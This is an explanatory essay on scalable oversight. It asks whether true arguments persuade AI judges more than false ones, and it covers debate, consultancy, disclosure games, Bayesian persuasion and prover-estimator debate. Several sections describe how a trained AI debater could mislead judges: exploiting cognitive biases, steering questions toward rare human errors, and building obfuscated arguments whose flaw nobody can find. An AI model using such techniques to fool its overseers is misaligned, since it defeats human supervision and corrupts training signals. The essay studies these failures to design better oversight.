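# Does persuasiveness track truth as judges become more capable?

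## The assumption that capable judges cannot be talked into falsehoods

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let a weaker judge accurately supervise a stronger AI system. The judge, either a person or a less capable model that the developers trust, hears arguments about an answer and decides whether the answer is correct. Several of these methods assume that true arguments will persuade a capable enough judge more than false ones will. If so, rewarding an AI system for convincing the judge should produce a truthful system. But if the assumption is wrong, the same reward teaches the system to mislead the judge in ways the judge is unlikely to notice.

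Developers already train language models on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and developers fit a second model to those preferences, then train the first to score well with it. This works as long as the raters can tell good responses from bad ones. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. For some tasks, an automatic test can replace the rater. But Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that an incomplete test can pass work that fails at the intended task. Many questions have no automatic test, so somebody has to judge the answers.

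### Debate and consultancy

Debate adds a second AI system to attack what the first one tells the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game in which two AI systems receive the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so training pushes both systems towards whatever wins.

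Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of dispute to a point the judge can settle, without listing everything relevant to the choice. If both are skilled, where the dispute ended is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a beginner cannot evaluate a professional's move but can count the score once two professionals have finished the game.

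In consultancy, a single AI system (the consultant) argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. Experimenters usually assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy as a stand-in for the RLHF signal, and most debate experiments use it as the baseline. In a variant called open consultancy, the system picks its own side, so a judge can score well by simply believing a system that is mostly truthful.

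Both procedures also need an unaided baseline, which is the judge's accuracy without reading any arguments. A judge who gets 80% of questions right after a debate, and would have got 80% right without it, has not become more accurate. Carro and colleagues measure this baseline by asking judges for their answer before the debate as well as after. They also have about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic, so they can count how many judges switch from false to true and how many switch from true to false.

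### Lying and refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues' proposal rests entirely on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent can easily win by refuting any lie. They support the claim with an argument from complexity theory, in which ideal debaters enable a limited judge to settle questions far too hard for the judge to settle alone. They also say that experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds in a given setting.

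The claim requires the debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. It also requires the judge to be open to correction. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so if one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues inferred that debate works above some threshold of judge performance, but left open whether humans are above it.

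The original rules depend on the same claim. They told judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues (2023) later relaxed this rule in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. If lies are easier to refute than truths, the best debaters will never lie under this rule. Otherwise, it punishes whichever debater the judge mistakes for the liar.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) asked whether people are good enough judges for debate. Irving and Askell pictured debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. Judges who have biases but are willing to drop them once someone points them out would reach better verdicts than they would by thinking alone. Debate would worsen the verdicts of judges who welcome anything that flatters their prejudices, and the most successful debater with such a judge would be a malicious one. Irving and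 Askell called the idea of a threshold between these two kinds of judge an intuition. They warned that the zone between the two might be very wide, or that the threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

Irving and Askell also ran a few informal debates between computer scientists, with laypeople as judges. In one, the judge picked the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. The honest debater could not see what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the mistake. In a later debate on another question, judges could interrupt to ask questions, and all of them identified the truth-teller. Irving and Askell did not offer these debates as data. Still, the failed one shows a gap in the 2018 claim, because a refutation wins only if the judge recognises it as one.

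That gap is still open. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to write out the full argument a developer would need to call a debate-trained system safe, and their assumptions include "good human input". In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) state the requirement in its most testable form: true arguments must have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge.

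### Accuracy, resistance and the truth advantage

"Better judges are harder to fool" can mean that better judges are right more often, that arguments of any kind change their minds less, or that arguments for true claims persuade them more than arguments for false ones, by a margin that widens as the judges improve. Debate depends on the third claim, and evidence for either of the first two does not establish it.

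Accuracy can rise without such a margin. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let a 2024 model choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed the model would therefore be over 90% accurate without exercising any oversight, and would believe a lie just as readily.

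Something similar may have happened with real people. Recchia and colleagues reexamined transcripts from a 2022 experiment in which people who could consult a chatbot beat both the chatbot and unassisted people on hard factual questions. Participants who ended with the right answer had taken fewer turns of conversation (4.52 on average) than those who ended with the wrong one (5.60), and accuracy was highest among those who sent the chatbot no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they did not. Question difficulty could also explain the pattern, since hard questions probably produce both longer conversations and more errors. But the strategy they describe would let assisted people beat both the chatbot and unassisted people even if no one could tell good arguments from bad ones.

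Resistance is no better as a substitute. A judge who never changes their mind is immune to lies and equally immune to correction.

The quantity that matters is the truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive a persuader is when arguing for a true answer than for a false one.

Truth advantage = P(persuaded | claim true) − P(persuaded | claim false)

A hypothetical judge accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a truth advantage of 40 percentage points. If the judge hears 100 claims and half are true, they accept 40 of the 50 true claims and 20 of the 50 false ones, so 40 of the 60 accepted claims (67%) are true. If only 10 of the 100 claims are true, the judge accepts 8 of them and 36 of the 90 false ones, so only 8 of the 44 accepted claims (18%) are true. The judge is equally discerning in both cases, but the proportion of true claims they hear is different, and the persuaders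 control that proportion.

A second invented judge, stricter than the first, accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

| | First judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts true claims | 80% | 60% |
| Accepts false claims | 40% | 20% |
| Truth advantage | 40 points | 40 points |
| Accuracy, half of claims true | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, one claim in ten true | 62% | 78% |
| True share of accepted claims, half of claims true | 67% | 75% |
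| True share of accepted claims, one in ten true | 18% | 25% |

The stricter judge is harder to persuade and, when lies are common, much more accurate, but both judges have the same truth advantage. An experimenter who saw only the 62% and the 78% might conclude that the stricter judge was better at telling truth from falsehood, when it is only less willing to accept claims, whether true or false.

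When a debate judge must pick one of two sides, every verdict for the true side is also a verdict against the false one. The truth advantage is therefore twice the judge's accuracy minus 100 points, so 70% accuracy gives an advantage of 40 points and 50% gives none. This formula doesn't work for consultancy, where the judge hears one side at a time and may usually believe the consultant whichever answer it defends.

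Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues made much the same argument when they proposed the agent score difference, the published measure most similar to the truth advantage. It is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, minus the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that one. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the result is about 0.29. The logarithms make this measure depend on the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas the truth advantage depends on the gap between them.

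Neither measure alone separates the effect of the argument from what the judge believed beforehand. A judge who already knows the answer will accept true claims and reject false ones however bad the arguments are, so either measure has to be reported with the judge's unaided baseline.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that persuasion can sway judges without adding to the truth advantage. They had 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates they had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by padding them out, adding jargon, slipping in fallacies or anchoring the reader on an early piece of information, without changing the evidence in the story. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to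 14.2), and the rewriting favoured the culprit's accuser as often as the innocent suspect's. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six language models, so 8.6 points is the effect of pre-selected tricks, and no single trick had a statistically significant effect by itself. The effect might cancel out if both debaters used the same tricks, but the danger is that a liar has more use for them.

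### Four kinds of competence

"Capable judge" is as loose a phrase as "harder to fool". At least four separate things can make a judge better.

Reasoning ability is the capacity to follow an argument and spot where it goes wrong. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference, and the judge can see that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and Askell argue that domain knowledge, which is knowing what the terms mean, differs from skill at judging, and they cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

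Access to evidence is whether the judge can see the facts in dispute. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, being more intelligent will not help the judge decide who is right. Looking at the coin would settle the question with almost no reasoning. The ability to check claims is a separate matter. The rater in the UK AISI example has all the evidence, because the code is on the screen, but cannot run the code. A judge can also check a decisive point while seeing almost none of the evidence. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. In informal play, the honest side usually won.

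Researchers have often used one of these in place of another, but a study that varies one is little evidence about the rest. In 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better reasoning. In their own experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two opposed programs, one honest and one lying, chose them. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues blamed a rule that let debaters reveal only lit pixels, which stopped an honest player from disproving an 8 by showing a dark patch where the 8 should be. The judge's reasoning was the same for every digit, so which lies worked depended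 on what it could see.

The same ambiguity runs through later work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate has a smaller advantage when judges can see a passage of text than when they cannot, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting the passage. This result does not show how a fully informed judge would fare against a cleverer debater. Other researchers pair a strong model as debater with a weaker one as judge. Carro and colleagues choose their models by scores on general benchmarks, arguing that this captures capability more broadly than hiding information does. However, benchmark scores reflect both reasoning and knowledge, so a difference between two judges cannot be attributed to either one specifically. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead isolate the means of checking claims by giving a calculator to the debaters but not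 to the judge.

### Strong judges and strong persuaders

Experimenters can vary the strength of both the judge and the persuader. The difference in strength between them is the capability gap. Scalable oversight exists because of this gap, since the systems that most need supervision are more capable than their supervisors. A finding that better judges resist today's persuaders does not establish whether they will still do so when persuaders also improve.

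Extra persuasive skill need not favour the truth. Suppose a stronger persuader faces the first invented judge and raises acceptance of true claims from 80% to 95%, and of false claims from 40% to 75%. The persuader is now better at arguing for both, but the truth advantage has halved from 40 points to 20. If acceptance of false claims had risen only to 45%, the advantage would have grown to 50 points. Greater persuasive skill is compatible with either result.

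Judges also look better than they are when the persuaders are weak. Irving and Askell warned that researchers who picked debaters at random could conclude that honesty wins, when practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. They wanted experimenters to train the debaters before measuring the judge. Human volunteers are a particular problem because many are out of practice at lying or dislike it, while a trained AI system may have neither handicap.

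A judge may have a large truth advantage on average across ordinary questions but none, or a negative one, on a few unusual ones. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that skilled debaters end up putting to them. Training could concentrate the debaters' questions on the small fraction where people go wrong, so a judge who errs on 1% of ordinary questions might err on most of those a debate reaches. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make the same point about AI systems that do safety research, arguing that optimisation concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An average measured on a neutral set of questions therefore overstates the protection a judge offers against a persuader that has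 been able to search for weak spots.

### Why truth might win, and why it might not

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, gives reasons to expect each outcome.

There are reasons to expect truth to have an advantage in argument. A true account is consistent with itself and with everything else people can observe, while anyone defending a falsehood eventually has to explain away a contradiction. True accounts also make better predictions. Jones and Bergen cite the theory that human reasoning evolved specifically to scrutinise claims from people who might be misleading us. They also cite jury theorems, mathematical results showing that pooling many people's opinions can cancel out individual errors. If all this is right, more persuasive AI might even improve public argument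 by finding the best case for sound but unintuitive positions.

However, a dishonest persuader can say whatever works, while an honest one is constrained by the facts. Jones and Bergen list some things besides truth that persuade people, including intuitive plausibility, the listener's psychological needs, and the impression that everyone else agrees. Young-earth creationism has all three in some communities. Jones and Bergen also borrow the biologists' idea of a supernormal stimulus, such as concentrated sugar, which satisfies an evolved craving better than the foods it evolved for. A thorough enough search might find "supernormal arguments", which satisfy people's sense of plausibility better than true arguments do.

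The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they assume different judges. Coherence protects only a judge who hears enough to notice a contradiction, remembers what the speaker said earlier, and can compare it with something outside the conversation. When the judge lacks the evidence, the time, or an opponent to point out the inconsistency, the liar's freedom matters more. On this reading, the truth advantage depends on the judge's situation, so the same person could have a large one in a debate and none in a short conversation with a fluent machine.

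For questions where nobody agrees on the truth, Jones and Bergen also suggest trying to persuade some people of a claim and others of its opposite, then comparing how often each attempt succeeds. If the rates are equal, truth cannot explain why people were persuaded. If one rate is higher, that side has some advantage, but only testing a question with a known answer can show whether the advantage comes from being true.

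## What theory proves about rational judges and limited judges

Economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about judges who rely on persuaders with a stake in the verdict. Economists usually assume a judge who reasons perfectly but lacks information. Computer scientists assume a judge who can see the whole question but has too little time to work through it. The conditions of these theorems matter as much as the results, because they specify what a judge must be able to do to reach the truth.

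### Silence as bad news

Suppose a used-car seller holds a certificate showing how many of five safety tests the car passed. Every score from 0 to 5 is equally likely. The seller can show the certificate or withhold it, but cannot forge one. The buyer pays more the higher they expect the score to be.

If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would expect the average score, 2.5. Sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 therefore do better by showing their certificates. The buyer now knows that a silent seller has a 0, 1 or 2, and expects a 1, so the seller with a 2 shows the certificate too. That leaves only 0 and 1 among the silent and lowers the buyer's expectation to 0.5, so the seller with a 1 also shows the certificate. The buyer then takes silence to mean a 0 and ends up knowing the score of every car, although every seller wanted to look as good as possible.

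Economists call this unravelling. The lecture slides *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (2023) give a shorter proof. The buyer assumes the lowest score consistent with what the seller shows, so a certificate folded to reveal only "at least 2" counts as a 2. The seller can therefore do no better than prove the exact score.

A judge in this position has the largest possible truth advantage, because they are left with no false impressions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) concluded that such a judge may not need to hear from a second party. But the judge has to be strategically sophisticated and know both which facts bear on the decision and what the interested party wants.

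The persuader must also be unable to lie. The car seller can leave things out, but anything the seller shows is true. If certificates were easy to forge, every seller would show a 5 and the certificates would carry no information. Many of the statements a judge hears from an AI system are closer to forgeable certificates, because the judge's own ability to check them is the only safeguard against false ones.

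The judge must also know what the persuader could have shown. Suppose half of all sellers never had their car tested and so have no certificate. Sellers with a 0 or a 1 can now hide among the untested cars, and the buyer values a silent seller's car at 2. If nine sellers in ten hold a certificate, the buyer values a silent seller's car at only 1, and only a seller with a 0 gains by hiding. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) proves a general version of this result, that a judge becomes more sceptical of incomplete disclosure exactly when the judge expects the persuader to hold more evidence, in a sense the paper defines. The judge therefore needs domain knowledge. A reader who doesn't know that a drug should have gone through a particular trial cannot count the missing trial against the person recommending it.

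### Rivals and naive judges

A naive buyer who keeps treating silence as a 2.5 will overpay for every car with a 0, 1 or 2. If a rival dealer can also get the certificate, and loses a sale whenever the buyer overrates the first dealer's car, the rival will show the bad certificates and the first dealer will show the good ones. The buyer then learns the score without having to think about what silence means.

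Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the judge's need for background knowledge and strategic sophistication. Without that opposition, competition does not generally protect a naive judge. For example, two dealers who sell the same car model would both keep quiet about a fault that all cars of that model share.

Debate relies on much the same mechanism, with one AI system rewarded for revealing what the other leaves out. But the rival dealer can help only because they have the certificate and can prove what it contains.

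In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback. The role of feedback matters for oversight because a judge ruling on questions too hard to settle independently may never find out which verdicts were wrong.

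Scepticism also depends on what people want to believe. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) ran disclosure games in which the hidden fact was either neutral or reflected on the receiver. People were much less sceptical when the sceptical reading threatened their self-image than when the fact was neutral. When the sceptical reading would have flattered them, they were no more sceptical than in the neutral case. So a person who can draw the right conclusion from silence on one subject may fail to do so on another.

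### A perfect reasoner who convicts too many people

Unravelling forces persuaders to disclose evidence that already exists. A persuader who decides which evidence to create can still sway a judge, even one who makes no reasoning errors.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge minds wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, so convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants convictions whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and updates by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

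With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is only 30% likely. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does best by choosing a deliberately imprecise investigation, which points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in every seven innocent ones.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows that half of the defendants with that result are guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce as many convictions as possible. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them.

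No investigation can do better against this judge. A particular result can raise or lower a rational judge's belief, but across all possible results the average belief must equal the starting belief of 30%. If it didn't, the judge could predict which way the evidence would push and should have moved already. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition Bayes plausibility. Let c be the share of defendants the judge convicts and s the certainty the judge demands. Each conviction uses up at least s of the available 0.30, so

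c × s ≤ 0.30, and therefore c ≤ 0.30 / s

Under a 50% standard, the prosecutor can get at most 0.30 / 0.5, or 60%, of defendants convicted. Under a 90% standard, the maximum is 0.30 / 0.9, or one third. Reaching it requires an investigation that wrongly points to guilt for one in 21 innocent defendants.

The table adds a credulous judge who convicts whenever the investigation points to guilt, without considering how the prosecutor designed it. The prosecutor can make this judge convict every time by designing an investigation that always points to guilt.

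| Per 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty | Credulous judge | Bayesian judge, 50% standard | Bayesian judge, 90% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty people the judge convicts | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Innocent people the judge convicts | 70 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Total convictions | 100 | 60 | 33.3 |
| Truth advantage | 0 points | 57 points | 95 points |
| Accuracy | 30% | 70% | 97% |

Reasoning ability helps here by cutting convictions from 100 to 60, because a Bayesian judge discounts a test that would have pointed to guilt anyway. But half of those convictions are still wrong, even though the Bayesian judge makes no reasoning errors. The further drop to 33 comes entirely from demanding more certainty.

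The judge with the 50% standard has a truth advantage of 57 points but is no more accurate than the unaided baseline, a judge who hears nothing and acquits everyone. Both are right 70% of the time, as the accuracy row shows, because the investigation adds 30 correct convictions and 30 wrongful ones, which cancel out.

Unlike the stricter invented judge compared earlier, this judge gains truth advantage by being strict, because the prosecutor knows the standard in advance and has to design a more informative investigation to meet it. Strictness helps only if such an investigation is possible. If the best available test can't make anyone more than 80% certain of guilt, a judge with a 90% standard would acquit everyone and be back at 70% accuracy. The judge also has to stick to the standard. Someone who minds both errors equally would be tempted to convict at 60%, so keeping the 90% standard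 requires either a binding rule or a judge who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

The model gives the prosecutor a lot of control, but also requires complete honesty about the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this is less restrictive than it looks. In the United States, prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. The outcomes would also be the same if the prosecutor could conceal results, provided that anything the prosecutor did say was verifiable and the judge knew which investigation had taken place. A sceptical judge would assume that a concealed result was bad for the prosecutor's case, but could not infer anything from a test that nobody ran.

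Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the persuader does at least as well in their model as under any other rules of communication, so no prosecutor could get more than 60 convictions per 100 from this judge. That limit depends on the judge knowing the true base rate and updating without error, so it does not apply to persuasion in general. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested the single-persuader model in a laboratory and found strong support for it. Senders chose noisy signals, and receivers followed the recommendations.

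### What a second investigator changes

The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge with 60 defendants who are each 50% likely to be guilty. If the defence can also commission tests, it can get 59 of them acquitted by proving that the other one is guilty. That leaves 29 guilty people among the 59, or just over 49%, so the judge acquits them all.

The prosecutor would respond with a different investigation, and the defence would respond in turn. They stop only when the judge is certain about every defendant. If the judge is unsure about a defendant but would acquit, the prosecutor gains from another investigation, and if the judge would convict, the defence does. Once no doubt remains, the judge convicts exactly the 30 guilty people. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in a draft on competition between persuaders, reached this conclusion for two completely opposed persuaders, under a condition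 on the signals available to them.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that competition among persuaders can increase or reduce the information they reveal. They also identified the exact condition under which competing persuaders reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. Roughly, each persuader must be able to supply alone any further information that all of them could supply together.

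Competition can fail without this. Suppose two parties each hold half of a torn document, and neither half means anything by itself. A single owner of both halves might want to publish them. With separate owners, neither gains by publishing alone, so both may stay silent.

When persuaders can choose from a very wide range of tests, including tests whose results correlate with their rivals', more competition tends to increase the amount of information revealed, as Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) showed in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing persuaders who revealed information one after the other also disclosed more in total than a lone persuader did.

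An AI debate between two copies of the same model might come close to meeting the condition, since each copy could in principle find whatever the other could. It would not meet the condition if one debater had private tools or data, or if a decisive test were too expensive for either to run. None of these theoretical models accounts for the time it takes to think.

### How a quick judge can settle a long question

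In computational complexity theory, a judge can have all the facts and still be unable to work out the answer. The theory measures how the work needed to settle a question grows as the question gets longer. For a "polynomial-time" judge, the number of steps allowed grows as some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. This is the standard mathematical model of a judge who can only make quick checks.

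If a single persuader gives such a judge a written proof, the judge can confirm a "yes" answer to any question in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs. In the 2018 paper that proposed debate, Irving and colleagues proved that two ideal debaters can help the same judge answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who would win from a given position in the board game Hex on an arbitrarily large board. Theorists expect PSPACE to be far larger than NP.

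A long calculation shows why an opponent helps so much. Alice claims that a calculation of about a million steps ends in "yes", and the judge has time to check one step. Alice writes down what the computer's memory would contain halfway through. Bob thinks the answer is "no", so he must dispute either the first half or the second. Alice then writes down the memory at the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on. After 20 rounds, one step is left for the judge to check.

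If Alice's answer is false, at least one of the two halves contains an error in every round, and an ideal Bob always chooses a half that does. If her answer is true, she can write down the true contents of memory at every stage, and Bob has no false half to choose. Either way, the honest debater wins. A calculation of 2^100 steps, far too long for any computer to run, would take only 100 rounds. Memory has to stay small because Alice must write it out each round.

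Real debates would be less tidy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI system writing a large change to software while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The writer traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library, a package of ready-made code. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. A human can look up which version is in use without understanding the rest of the software.

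That lookup has to be reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers a question in one step and whose answer counts as the truth. Their theorems therefore assume that the judge gets the last step right and do not explain how.

A judge who is right on average can still rule for a dishonest debater. A judge who gets 99% of single steps right would get about 10,000 wrong in a million-step calculation. A dishonest Alice needs only one of those steps where an error changes the final answer. She gives the true contents of memory up to that step, makes an error the judge will accept, and calculates correctly from there. Even an ideal Bob, who leads the debate to the false step, loses because the judge accepts it. This is the most extreme form of the problem Irving warned about in 2025, when he discussed rare human errors.

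The original theory also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as too strong an assumption. To play perfectly, Alice must know the contents of memory halfway through a calculation that no computer could finish, and Bob must know which half is wrong. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

### The flaw nobody can find

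Suppose Alice argues for a false conclusion in a thousand steps, each of which looks plausible. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so he knows that at least one step is wrong. But he can't tell which one, and neither can Alice. If exactly one step is flawed and Bob picks a step at random, he has a one in a thousand chance of finding the flaw, and Alice wins the debate if he misses it.

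Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. In one example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime. She splits this into a thousand smaller claims, each that the number has no divisor in a certain range. Bob runs a quick test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal what divides it, so he knows that at least one of Alice's smaller claims is false. To identify a false one, he would have to find a divisor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for large enough numbers.

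Bob could tell the judge that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound thousand-step argument. If the judge accepts the objection, they will reject many sound arguments along with the bad ones, and if they ignore it, they will let obfuscated arguments through. Without other evidence, the judge's truth advantage on such arguments is close to zero. More intelligence would help only if it let the judge find a flaw that two stronger debaters had missed.

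Alice can benefit from an obfuscated argument without knowing where its errors are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's earlier empirical work on debate, and suggest that some kinds of debate are likely to drift towards them. If training rewards whatever wins, a system could learn to produce these arguments without that knowledge.

### Writing out every step

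One solution is to forbid Alice from hiding difficulty inside her steps. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, the debaters must write out a full argument whose every step a human could judge. Bob can then go through it step by step, and the judge needs to check only the small part in dispute.

The name refers to two kinds of efficiency. The judge does little work, and an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with vastly more. This removes the original requirement that debaters have unlimited computation. The prime-number trick also no longer works, because a human can't directly judge the claim "no divisor lies in this range." Alice would have to write out every division, and there are far too many.

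But some honest arguments are also too long to write out. In the software example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this requirement a significant sacrifice, because debaters can no longer skip the parts that nobody disputes. So doubly-efficient debate covers a smaller set of problems.

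### Putting odds on every step

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short route but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. This continues until they reach something a human can judge. Alice now has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, instead of Bob having to find the flaw in her argument as in earlier versions. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

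Bob can undermine the conclusion of the thousand-step argument without finding its one hidden flaw, by giving every step a probability of 99.9%. These probabilities work like betting odds. If Alice bets that a particular step is true, she will usually win a tiny amount and occasionally lose a large one, and on average she breaks even. She can profit only if she knows something about the flaw's location that Bob's probabilities don't reflect. But her conclusion needs all thousand steps to hold, and if errors were independent, the chance of that would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

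Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than the prover does. Their theorem shows that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even one who obfuscates. It also shows that an honest prover can always win, provided she can split her claim into solvable parts in a stable way.

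Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts should not have a large effect on the truth of the whole. To see why, suppose Alice's argument depends on a thousand steps, all of them true, and a dishonest Bob gives each one a probability of 99.9%. Each figure is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing by disputing any one of them. Together, though, the errors cut the apparent chance that she is right from 100% to 37%. Her argument is unstable because it fails if any single step is false. An argument that software works because it passed at least 900 of 1,000 varied tests could meet the requirement, since a little extra doubt about each test barely affects the conclusion.

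They argue that the stability requirement is natural when human judgements are imprecise, because people should distrust any conclusion that depends on a precise combination of vague claims. That seems right for much everyday reasoning, but it is less reassuring for subjects such as mathematics, where a sound argument can be long and every step needed, although computer proof checkers can handle some of those arguments. Alice needs only one stable way of making her case, even if many unstable ones exist. It is unknown how often a stable one exists for the questions developers most want to ask.

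When no stable argument exists, the procedure rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since the procedure cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The truth advantage can therefore be large for questions with stable arguments and disappear for the rest, while false claims still fail on average. A developer would lose some correct answers, which may be acceptable when training a system but could be a serious problem if the system is being built to answer the hard questions.

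Brown-Cohen and colleagues' July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint and changes the definition of stability. The first definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that one part of the argument holds given that others do. The corrected definition limits how much the result can depend on changes to the probability of each part taken separately.

The main results also apply only to questions for which a correct "yes" and a correct "no" each have a proof that could be checked in a set number of steps by consulting human judgement. Bob's guarantee holds on average over a given set of questions, so it can fail on some of them. It also assumes that Bob has adapted to Alice. The proof fixes Alice's strategy and then builds Bob's by repeatedly playing Alice against herself. In real training, both systems change together, so Alice could be ahead for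 a while. The proof also still treats human judgement as an oracle, so this procedure is no better than the original one at catching a systematic human error at the last step.

### What each theorem requires of the judge

The four kinds of competence play very different parts in these results.

| Result | Reasoning ability | Domain knowledge | Access to evidence | Ability to check claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
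| One persuader discloses everything | Draws the right conclusion from silence | Knows what the persuader could show and wants | Only what the persuader shows | Needed, since lies would undo the result |
| Opposed persuaders disclose everything | Little | Little | Only what the rivals show | Needed |
| A Bayesian judge limits wrongful convictions | Perfect | Knows the base rate and how the persuader designed the test | Only what the test reveals | Needed, or an honest report of the result |
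| Debate, in all three versions | Enough for one small step | Enough for one small step | Enough to settle that step | Must not fail on that step |

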